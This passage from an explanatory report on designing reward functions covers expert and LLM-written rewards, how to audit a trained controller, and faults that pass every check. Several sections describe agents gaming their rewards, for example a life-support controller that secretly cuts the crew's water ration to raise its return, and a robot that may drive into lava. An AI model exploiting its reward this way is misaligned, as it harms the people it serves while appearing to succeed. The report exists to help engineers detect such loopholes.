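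Random variation between training runs also lowers these correlations, but some differences were far too large for it to explain. One reward led to about 232,000 well-fed steps over all of training with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the test 30 times.

In a second experiment, 30 experts had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. On average they tried about four different rewards. The researchers checked for overfitting among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them, or 68 per cent, had discarded a reward that produced at least four more well-fed steps per episode than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With that threshold, the 68 per cent includes some mild cases, but others were severe. With DDQN, one expert's discarded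 reward produced about 138,000 well-fed steps and the submitted one about 1,000.

Many submitted rewards also described the wrong task. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the experts' rewards led to the right best policy, but with food and water as far apart as possible, only 47 per cent did. Most experts had rated how good each situation was, without considering how the rewards would add up. One chose:

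| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. By a rough calculation with the food nine steps away, an agent that stays by the water earns about 0.18 per step. One that goes to eat usually has to walk back both hungry and thirsty, and earns about 0.13 per step even if it never gets thirsty on the way out. As in the habitat's bare-survival run, a small reward for a tolerable state outweighs the goal when the agent can collect it at every step.

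Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions. One defines the task and stays fixed, while designers tune the other to help a particular algorithm learn. They can then compare algorithms consistently using the fixed one.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In a system called Eureka, GPT-4 writes the code for many rewards, the system trains an agent on each, and GPT-4 revises the most successful. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. But people must supply the measure of success that Eureka uses to choose between rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka cannot define good performance for itself.

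Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to do without such a measure in a car-racing game. They instructed the system to produce an agent that wins races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs to select the best, and a person described what that agent was doing wrong.

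The researchers set limits on how long the final agents could spend touching other cars and how long they could spend off the track. They based these limits on GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined by hand. All ten final agents stayed within both limits, and three finished higher than GT Sophy on average. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits.

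Yet when GPT-4.1 chose the better of two agents, its choice matched a person's 74 per cent of the time, nearly as often as two people's choices matched each other (79 per cent). Picking the better agent is probably easier than noticing that both break the rules. Much stronger models have appeared since, and their comments may be better.

Ma and colleagues also used a version of the alignment score to decide which five rewards to train. They later found that the score reliably predicted which agent was better only after about 100 comparisons. Their system had collected at most 40, so using the score to choose rewards probably helped little. In the simpler task that Muslimani and colleagues used in 2025, scores based on 12 runs closely matched scores based on 1,200, though a full ranking of 12 runs already contains 66 comparisons.

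Engineers should also check generated rewards for bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that the rewards its method generates are not generally potential-based, so they may change which policy is best.

### Checks on a trained controller

After training, engineers should record each term of the reward separately. If the habitat's controller learned to use the quarter ration, the hourly record would change as follows:

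| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Water | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The separate terms show that the apparent progress in the total came entirely from a 75 per cent cut in the water drawn, which should prompt the engineers to check the crew's ration.

Knox and colleagues suggest a way to confirm a suspected loophole. Engineers take a recorded run, change it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and recalculate the return. If the return falls, as it would here with the full ration restored, the reward encourages that behaviour.

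Engineers also need measures that the agent was not trained on, such as the crew's ration or completed work. If the return is high and the crew is doing badly, the reward is at fault. If both are poor, the algorithm may have failed to learn. Most of the shaped driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail came from papers that did not report returns, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart. An outside measure becomes less independent each time designers use it to adjust the reward. In the racing experiments, collision time alone would have missed agents that took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers also measured time off the track.

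The last step is to test the controller in conditions it did not meet in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on the terrain type its software recognises. When the robot first encounters lava, the software's classification is meaningless and the reward is arbitrary, so the robot may drive into it. Habitat engineers could test a larger crew, a blocked filter or a mission twice as long, just as tests in new buildings showed that penalty weights that had looked adequate in training were not. They should also repeat the tests after longer training or with a larger network, because behaviour can change suddenly.

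### Faults that pass every check

A ranking test covers only the runs that someone thought to include. The habitat reward with c = 2 and a shortage penalty ranks all four runs correctly and has a perfect alignment score. Now add a fifth run in which the crew gets full water rations but the air plant runs on reduced power. The air is thin, though never thin enough to end the mission, and the habitat uses 2 kilowatt-hours an hour instead of 3. This run returns

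720 × (2 − 0.20 − 0.12) ≈ 1,210

which is more than the healthy run's 1,138. Designers who knew that a learned life-support controller had let the air run low in 2001 would probably include such a run. Others might not.

Small errors in a reward function can also change the best policy while leaving every ranked pair in the right order. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which slightly rewarding a means as if it were an end leads to very poor results. The bonus for refilling the habitat's water tank rewards a means in this way, and it can leave all the example runs in the same order.

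The rankings may be wrong. If the designers don't know that a certain level of carbon dioxide causes headaches, they may rank a run at that level first, and a reward function that repeats their mistake will get a perfect score. The simulator can also be wrong. If its crew members recover instantly from every shortage, both the audit and the tests after training will understate the harm.
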